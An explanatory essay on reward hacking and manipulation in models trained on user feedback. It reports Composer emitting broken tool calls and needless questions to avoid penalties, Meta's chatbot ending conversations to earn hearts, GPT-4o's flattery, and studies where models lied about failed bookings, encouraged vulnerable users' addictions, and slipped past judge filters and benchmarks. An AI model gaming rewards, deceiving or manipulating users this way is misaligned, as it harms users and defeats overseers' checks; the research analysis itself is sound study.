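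A customer can also want something unwise. The shop's owner may want to give store credit for every late refund, although the shop can't afford it. If the assistant does this, the mistake is the owner's, because the assistant followed his wishes. A rough way to tell this from proxy gaming is to show the customer how the number went up. The owner would stand by the store credit, but he wouldn't count a shopper who gave up as a success. Flattery is harder to classify, because people may enjoy it until somebody points it out.

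### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms behind it, which Garrabrant had proposed in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Regressional Goodhart comes from chance. Suppose the vendor tries 20 versions of the assistant at the furniture shop, each on about 130 cases, and keeps the one whose drafts staff most often send unchanged. The versions' true keep rates average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the small samples add a random error of 4 points. If the winner scored 79%, its expected true rate is

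70 + 9 × 3² / (3² + 4²) = 73.2%.

The winner is probably better than average, but nearly two thirds of its apparent lead was luck. This is the same calculation as shrinkage for new customers. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. With errors like these, the effect makes the vendor too optimistic but doesn't make the service worse.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes a proxy beyond the range where it was reliable. The shop's logs may show that staff prefer 120-word replies to 40-word ones. A reward model trained on those logs can give longer replies higher scores at any length, and the assistant then learns to write 600-word replies that nobody wants to read. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

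In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated in the logs, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Replies that end with "Glad we could sort this out" rarely lead to reopened cases, because staff write the sentence only after solving the problem. If the assistant adds it to every reply, the reward model may predict fewer reopened cases, even though adding it doesn't help solve the customer's problem.

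Adversarial Goodhart involves people with their own goals. If the payroll company pays employees a bonus for cases that stay closed, employees can log a returning client's complaint as a new case, and the assistant will learn from false outcomes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Training can produce similar behavior in a model, because the model learns whatever earns the reward.

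### How far training can push a proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as training raises a proxy score. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model.

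The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. Here α describes the initial improvement and β describes how quickly over-optimization eats into it. In the second formula, quality peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

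Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimized responses become unlike those the reward model learned from. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on their settings.

A reward model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance. The furniture shop might get about 370 useful comments a week, so even if each one became a comparison, the shop would need five or six weeks to collect 2,000. A vendor could shorten the wait by starting from a reward model trained on other customers' data.

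The setup can't show everything that might go wrong with real people, because the gold model's ratings are correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models weren't capable enough for adversarial Goodhart, and they warned against extrapolating their results to stronger models.

Later studies have found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a rubric (a checklist of criteria) as the reward. On a separate set of questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites research showing that DPO, which has no separate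 reward model, also deteriorates when the policy moves far enough from its starting point.

True quality doesn't always fall, though. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), it levelled off, even though between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in true quality. Quality can also decline from the start. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of too much optimization depends heavily on how common huge errors in the proxy are. If they are extremely rare, too much optimization is merely useless, but if they are more common, it favors the responses that the proxy overrates most and leaves the customer worse off.

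The amount of data also limits how far it is safe to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. σ is the spread in quality among possible responses, and p is the share of them relevant to a given request. The square root appears because the problem resembles picking the best of many random draws, where the best of a million is only slightly better than the best of a thousand.

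With p = 0.1, the limit for a customer with 1,000 comparisons is about two thirds of the limit for one with a million. The smaller customer reaches its limit at a KL divergence of 5.3 and the larger one at 12.2. Going further risks over-optimization, so a vendor that allows every customer the same KL divergence will push small customers' models too far or hold large customers' models back. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, again with a reward model in place of people, a formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

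Proxy gaming can happen without changing the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case where a revised prompt raised the score for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had begun to imitate the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects. In another incident, corrupted labels caused correct compliance rules to be removed. A firm that freezes its model and updates only a page of notes can therefore have the same problem, although it can read the notes to see what changed.

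### Cursor's Composer

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, say this avoids a weakness of simulated training, which is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. One cycle works as follows:

1. The current version of Composer serves users, and the software collects billions of tokens from these interactions.
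2. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day and keep the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy and needs large batches even when the data is fresh, and that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

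In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response latency fell by 10.3%. These results suggest a modest improvement, but the post doesn't give sample sizes or baseline rates. Some of the drop in dissatisfied messages may have come from the shorter wait.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call, so those attempts never received a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

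Discarding broken calls from the training data did harm because it let Composer avoid the penalty for failed edits. Suppose a successful edit earns +1, a failed edit earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 on average, so training makes such attempts less probable. Other outputs become more probable instead, and these can include broken calls, which carry no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

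The other way was to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and a question contains no edit to penalize. This is hard to recognize in a single conversation, because asking is the right thing to do when a request is ambiguous. With the invented rewards above, a question would earn more reward than an edit only when the edit's chance of success was below 50%. Cursor's actual reward had a quirk, which the post doesn't explain, that kept the incentive from ever reversing in favor of editing. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

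*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that learned a similar behaviour, which the paper calls strategic abstention. After training, the model's accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers also grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a client who judged them by how professional they looked would have seen an improvement.

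Cursor is exploring how to tailor Composer to particular organizations whose code differs from the average. Jackson and colleagues argue that real-time training suits this because it can use interactions from each organization's own users. But a single organization may not produce enough data for the large batches the method needs. Cursor also expects agents to work for hours before a user returns. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging finished work.

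### Meta's love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the study that used heart emojis as its signal, Meta's researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts. They then tested each version on at least a million real prompts:

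| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The 28% increase is well beyond chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%.

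At the higher weight, the chatbot began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then did so again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This happened because people in the training data often left a heart as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. This is causal Goodhart, since people who are happy with a conversation may say goodbye and leave a heart, but a goodbye from the chatbot doesn't make them happy.

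The goodbyes can't explain most of the extra hearts. If a goodbye doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by about 2%. The rest of the 28% increase must have come from other changes, most visibly a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Some users probably preferred the new tone, but the hearts don't show whether the chatbot was more useful to them, and the helpfulness score fell.

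Meta had good reason to trust its measure before the experiment, because the reward model's score had predicted how often users gave hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95. Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to get hearts. When it did, the prediction still held in that the chatbot received more of them, but it remained doubtful how well hearts reflected a response's value to users.

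Meta used hearts as a proxy for long-term satisfaction. New users whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The aggressive version raised the heart rate by 28%, but this was an increase of only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds by only about 0.02%.

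The researchers found that adjusting the weights effectively limited the gaming, and they considered the lower weight a good balance. Still, the version with that weight said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original. They suggest that later work reward hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where it made sense.

### The GPT-4o update

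On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

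The new signal could change the model's behaviour without dominating the old one. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while the ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.4, the honest reply still has the higher total. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering one does. *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, by contrast, found that sycophancy didn't grow during training, because none of its reward models scored it higher.

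Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the model.

By Sunday, 27 April, usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to make several changes:

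- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to the judgment of people who try the model.
- It would consider an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

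In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily and give users more ways to personalize ChatGPT. Longer-term signals would probably have helped, since the problem became obvious within days. But a person who comes to depend on flattery might stay satisfied for a long time.

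The episode is reasonably good evidence that rewarding a model for high user ratings can contribute to flattery. It's unclear how much the reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Whether this was proxy gaming depends on whose goal we consider. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to help people explore ideas and make decisions, and ratings were a poor proxy for that. But if a user knowingly wanted flattery, the model was doing what that user asked.

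### Moloch's Bargain

The person who judges a response is sometimes not the customer. When a shop uses a model to write product descriptions, the shop is the customer, but shoppers decide whether the descriptions work. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training that rewards success with such an audience. They had models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events.

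For each item, a model wrote two versions from a factual source, such as a product description. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the versions and chose one. Training then made the majority's choice more probable. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou trained on 1,024 items for each task and tested on another 1,024. They had instructed the models to stay truthful, and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content. With text feedback, the results were:

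| Task and model | Wins against untrained model | Type of false content | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
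| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, it changed the reported number of deaths from at least 78 to 80.

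Two of the study's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different training methods, although the abstract says that one accompanied the other. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The 14.0% rise comes from the version in the table and amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. The abstract's election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other's increase in disinformation.

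The social media result for Qwen is much stronger, with about 32 additional false posts in 1,024. But Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more often. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, place and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation and populism increased again, by an average of 18.0% and 19.3% respectively. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. Training for an audience's approval can therefore make a model less truthful, but how often this happens depends on the model, the task and the audience.

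They also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to its 55.9% success rate with the simulated audience. Fewer than 3% of its pitches contained a detected misrepresentation, so false claims can't account for much of its advantage. The false claims seem to be a side effect of learning to write attractive descriptions. A shop could therefore get most of the benefit without them if it could reliably reject false pitches during training.

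### Whether real users make gaming easier to catch

Jackson and colleagues admit that real-time training gives a model more opportunities to exploit a reward, but they argue that gaming is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. In real use, people are trying to get things done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report that the developer can use to improve the training. This requires that real users are harder to fool than simulated graders, that gaming becomes visible, and that the developer then repairs the reward. The cases support these premises to different degrees:

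| Case | Did users push back? | How did the gaming become visible? | Did the developer repair the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer, broken tool calls | Their reactions weren't counted | Not explained | Yes |
| Composer, needless questions | Not reported | Monitoring of the edit rate | Yes |
| Meta, needless goodbyes | Not in the measure, since hearts increased | Researchers read the replies | Partly, by lowering a weight |
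| GPT-4o, flattery | Not in the A/B test, but within days of release | Usage and feedback after release | It restored the old model and promised changes |
| *Moloch's Bargain*, false claims | Not tested for false claims | Purpose-built checks | Not attempted |

The claim that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones is most plausible for programming, where a user can run the code and see that it fails. It is much less plausible when people can't check what they receive. Someone whose assistant falsely confirms a booking, for example, will be satisfied until they arrive. The people in El and Zou's test hardly differed from the simulated audience, though they saw only the descriptions and not the products. El and Zou expect real users to penalize some fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge.

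Real users also can't correct a model if the reward leaves out their reactions. A programmer who got a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but Cursor had discarded the example. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but Composer's reward didn't capture what users wanted, which is why both of its tricks worked.

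Gaming raises the reward or avoids a penalty, so a developer who watches only the reward will see an improvement. Cursor discovered Composer's needless questions because it also tracked how often the model edited code. Meta's researchers discovered the goodbyes by reading replies, a method they say doesn't scale. At OpenAI, the update did well on the measurements, but a few people doubted it. Somebody eventually noticed in all these cases, but that is weak evidence that every hack becomes visible, because companies can't publish posts about gaming they haven't found.

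Gaming is also harder to detect in a single customer's data. Suppose Composer normally edits code in 60% of conversations, and a bad update lowers this to 55%. With 10,000 conversations before and after the update, the drop would be unmistakable. But an organization with 100 conversations in each period would see a drop of at least five points about a quarter of the time even if the update had no effect. If Cursor specializes Composer by organization, it will need other ways to detect these changes, such as combining results from many organizations.

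**The developer then repairs the reward.** Cursor did this in both of its cases. Meta reduced the gaming but didn't eliminate it, and OpenAI's quickest remedy was to undo the update. Repairs also depend on what the developer considers a fault. In El and Zou's sales task, the seller profits from a more persuasive pitch even when a false claim in it harms the shopper, so a seller may have little reason to fix the reward unless the law or its reputation gives it one.

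A developer can also repair a reward model by regularly retraining it on fresh feedback. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, improves the final score by βd log k. Going from one round to five therefore helps as much as going from five to 25. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later research that also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining. Fresh feedback also doesn't help if the signal itself is flawed. Meta could have retrained its reward model on reactions to the latest goodbyes, but the model would still have been learning from hearts.

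If all customers share one reward function, the vendor can fix a fault in it once for everyone, as Cursor did when it began to penalize broken tool calls. Other faults are specific to one customer, as when the payroll employees log complaints as new cases. If a vendor had 10,000 customers and each one's model developed one such fault a year, the vendor would have to find and repair about 27 a day.

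## Manipulation and flattery aimed at particular customers

Composer's needless questions and Meta's needless goodbyes raised the reward with users in general. A personalized model can also learn that a reply raises the reward with one person but not with another.

Paid annotators are mostly safe from targeted manipulation because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on the average annotator, such as sounding confident, but it can't single out an annotator who never checks facts. A deployed assistant often has the user's past messages, and sometimes a page of notes about the user, which it could use to tailor its tricks to that person.

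Suppose two employees at the payroll company approve the assistant's work. Ana opens the client's record to confirm each change. Ben has forty cases waiting and approves whenever the assistant says it made the change. When a change fails, neither employee gives approval if the assistant admits it. If the assistant claims the change succeeded, Ben approves and Ana gets angry. The assistant therefore gets the most reward by telling Ana the truth and lying to Ben. Ben is a gameable user, meaning someone from whom a model can get positive feedback by harmful means.

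### Four simulated environments

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether ordinary training on user feedback leads to such behaviour. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used language models to play the users. There were four environments:

| Environment | The user's situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
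|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action-advice | Is unsure whether to do something risky, such as smoking for the first time | Doing it and having a good experience | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
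| Political-questions | Asks about a contested issue and reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Training repeated the same cycle many times:

1. The latest version of the model talked to simulated users for one or two turns.
2. The model that played the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and ignored the rest.
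4. KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad, updated the model.

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some bad advice in action-advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. KTO had no special way to search for such behaviour, so it could only reinforce random variations in the model's replies that users rated slightly higher, and each round started from the result of the last.

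In one therapy-talk case, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work, selling it, and replacing it after a win. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her how to hide it. In booking-assistance cases, the model often claimed that a failed booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the user really wanted to travel given the weather, or kept asking for details as if nothing had failed.

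Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Some behaviours also spread to situations the models hadn't been trained on. For example, a model trained only on action-advice also lied about bookings.

### Targeting 2% of users

In these first experiments, every user was gameable. That is plausible for booking-assistance, since users can't see the tool calls, but not for therapy-talk, where many people would prefer honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mix of gameable and non-gameable users. Notes from earlier conversations described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

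Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else suitable advice. In a version trained with 10% gameable users, the model's advice to a restaurant owner depended on the notes about him. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether to take a little to get through his shifts. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as relying too much on the chatbot, but warned him against it and suggested other ways to handle stress when they described him as willing to examine his addiction.

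Training can produce this behaviour even though the extra reward is tiny. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and a warning 3, and everyone else does the reverse. With 2% gameable users, the averages are:

| Policy | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone | 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 3 = 8.88 | 0% |
| Encourage everyone | 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 9 = 3.12 | 100% |
| Encourage only gameable users | 0.98 × 9 + 0.02 × 9 = 9.00 | 2% |

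Targeting improves the average by only 0.12. But KTO in this setup learned from extreme ratings, which include the gameable users' low ratings for warnings. If the software pooled all users before picking the worst sixteenth, the 2% who are gameable could supply up to a third of the thumbs-down examples.

The harm barely shows in the average. Out of 10,000 conversations, 200 are with gameable users and all 200 are harmful, but the model is still 98% harmless overall, the same score as a model that gives every user bad advice 2% of the time. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), and if they saw one, they could easily mistake it for an occasional slip.

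Because notes that call someone gullible are an unusually obvious cue, Williams and colleagues tried others, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target "gullible" ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first make a safety-trained model more careful.

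In another version, both kinds of user started with identical messages, so the model had to infer the kind of user from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. At these rates, targeting wouldn't improve the model's overall ratings if only 2% of users were gameable. Out of 10,000 users, the model would behave harmfully with 150 gameable ones and 1,960 others, and the others would rate it badly. The result with 2% therefore depends on a fairly reliable cue, which a product that keeps notes on its users may well provide.

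### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public datasets of preferred and rejected answers. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The likely reason is that a model can give safe answers to those datasets' prompts and still encourage a user whose notes mark them as gameable.

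They then had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried four versions of this filter:

- The judge had a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour.
- The judge had a list of principles to apply.
- The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and the software removed anything above 2.
- The software used the removed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them.

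Filtering often helped, but no version of it was consistently the best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge caught most openly harmful replies, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed many of the subtler attempts to influence the user.

The booking result is the most worrying for a company that relies on a filter. Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge could see the failed tool calls and had been told that users couldn't, and that hiding an error was deceptive. A user would probably discover a false booking at the hotel desk, but someone persuaded to stay at home may never learn that the tool had failed.

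### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues also tested the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether including the user's opinion about the answer to a quiz question changes the model's accuracy. In the other, the model gives feedback on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution and is told, for example, that the user wrote it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

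Even models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same on the tests as they had before training. When 2% of users in therapy-talk were gameable, the model's scores did not differ from the original model's. Safety data made the scores more misleading, because it improved them while the model kept encouraging harmful habits.

The tests missed the behaviour because a poem or a quiz question gives no sign that the user is gameable. A judge model recognized the more obvious harm in therapy-talk and political-questions when it read conversations like those used in training. But usually only the developer has such conversations, so an outside tester who gets just the model may never write a prompt that includes the cue.

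Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve this either. Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write its motives before each reply. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though in the methamphetamine case it also wrote that validating the man's beliefs would keep him coming back. The prompt pressed the model hard to explain itself, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so the explanations are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. They do suggest that a monitor looking for openly malicious reasoning would miss most cases.

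### Personalization as a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker usually plants it. Williams and colleagues argue that personalization can produce similar behaviour without an attacker, with a user's profile as the trigger. The experiment with favourite colours supports the comparison well, because liking red has nothing to do with whether someone should gamble.

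Targeting also looks harder to detect than a backdoor. An engineer can search for backdoors by looking for inputs that unexpectedly change a model's behaviour, but a personalized model is supposed to behave differently for different customers. For example, the furniture shop's name should lead to an offer of store credit and the payroll company's name to a refusal. To distinguish these intended differences from targeting, the engineer has to ask whether the customer would approve of how the model gets its good ratings.

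Williams and colleagues suggest that users could also create backdoors themselves, deliberately or by accident, if their feedback trains a model to behave harmfully whenever their profile appears. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues used malicious ratings to change a shared model's answers, even when the attacker's prompts were absent. One user can harm everyone this way, while the harm in therapy-talk comes from training on everyone's feedback and falls on a few users who never meant to attack anything.

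Williams and colleagues expect the problem to get worse if each user has their own adapter. They didn't test this, but the arithmetic supports it. In a shared model, targeting raised the average rating by 0.12 points. An adapter trained only on a gameable user's ratings would gain 6 points, 50 times as much, by switching from warnings to encouragement, and it wouldn't need to recognize the user. But one person provides little data, so training may take longer to find the harmful strategy.

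### How far the results apply to real products

The main objection is that the study involved no real people. The models simulating gameable users gave high ratings to harmful advice because the researchers had set them up to do so. Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation doesn't need to represent most users, because targeting emerged even when only 2% of the simulated users were gameable. They also argue that an experiment that repeatedly retrained a chatbot on vulnerable people's feedback would be expensive and could be unethical.

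This reply shows that the danger is possible, but not how often it would occur, since real gameable users may be harder to recognize and their ratings less consistent. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which models learned through training to mislead human annotators about whether answers were correct, and they expect users to be easier to game than annotators because the model knows more about them. That seems reasonable, but convincing someone that a wrong answer is right is quite different from encouraging an addiction.

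The environments were also easy to exploit. The booking tool never worked, and users who took a harmful action had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how common it is. If a real tool fails once in a hundred attempts, lying about the failure is still rewarded in that conversation, but training will include far fewer such conversations.

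All the models were small by current standards. A larger model might have more robust safety training or be better at recognizing gameable users. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. Their attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were inconclusive because training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns.

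Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. They suggest a connection but can't show that the training was responsible. The evidence from the GPT-4o update is stronger, but that model flattered people in general rather than targeting particular customers.

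### Flattery without any training

Vendors can't avoid flattery just by freezing the weights. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for their ordinary questions for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a short memory profile made from them, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

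| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profiles came from the same conversations, so they can't have contained more information about the students. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize that accompanied each profile may have mattered more than the profile's details about the student. Even unrelated conversations with no personal details made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. In the two models tested, a better understanding of a student's personality didn't significantly increase agreement.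 So most of this flattery probably wasn't aimed at the particular person.

Political explanations gave a different result. Students rated how closely two models' explanations of policy matched their own views. Context alone made no significant difference, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Ratings rose by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale for students whose views the model inferred very accurately. This is tailoring to the individual, though an explanation that fits the reader's politics isn't necessarily misleading.

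Wang and colleagues also measured how profiles and retrieved memories affect sycophancy. On their scale, 100 means that an answer hasn't shifted towards the user's preferences at all. Averaging their results over the 13 models gives:

| Context | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9 |
| Retrieved memories | 67.3 |
| Profile | 30.9 |
| Both | 25.3 |

The profile caused most of the sycophancy, and adding memories made little further difference. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. They also took 1,000 questions that had drawn sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 different personal contexts. Only 5.5% of the cases depended on a specific profile, while 57.8% showed a general tendency toward sycophancy. The models seem to flatter almost anyone by agreeing with the opinions in their profile.

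Adding a profile had a much smaller effect on accuracy, lowering scores on mathematics, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by at most 4.3 points. The large fall in the sycophancy score should be interpreted with some caution, because the scale counts a shift towards the user's preferences as a fault even if the user might find it helpful.

### How memory can preserve a mistake

Suppose a payroll employee tells the assistant in March that overtime is tax-free. The assistant corrects her, but the memory software saves only "User says overtime is tax-free". When she asks for help with a payslip in June, the software gives the assistant her mistake without the correction.

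Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this kind of failure. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked models a related question, with either the whole conversation in the prompt or notes from one of three commercial memory systems. They counted how often a model abandoned an answer it had got right without context and chose the user's wrong one. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

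| Context | Switched, science and medicine | Switched, moral questions | Accuracy, moral questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% | 89.7% |
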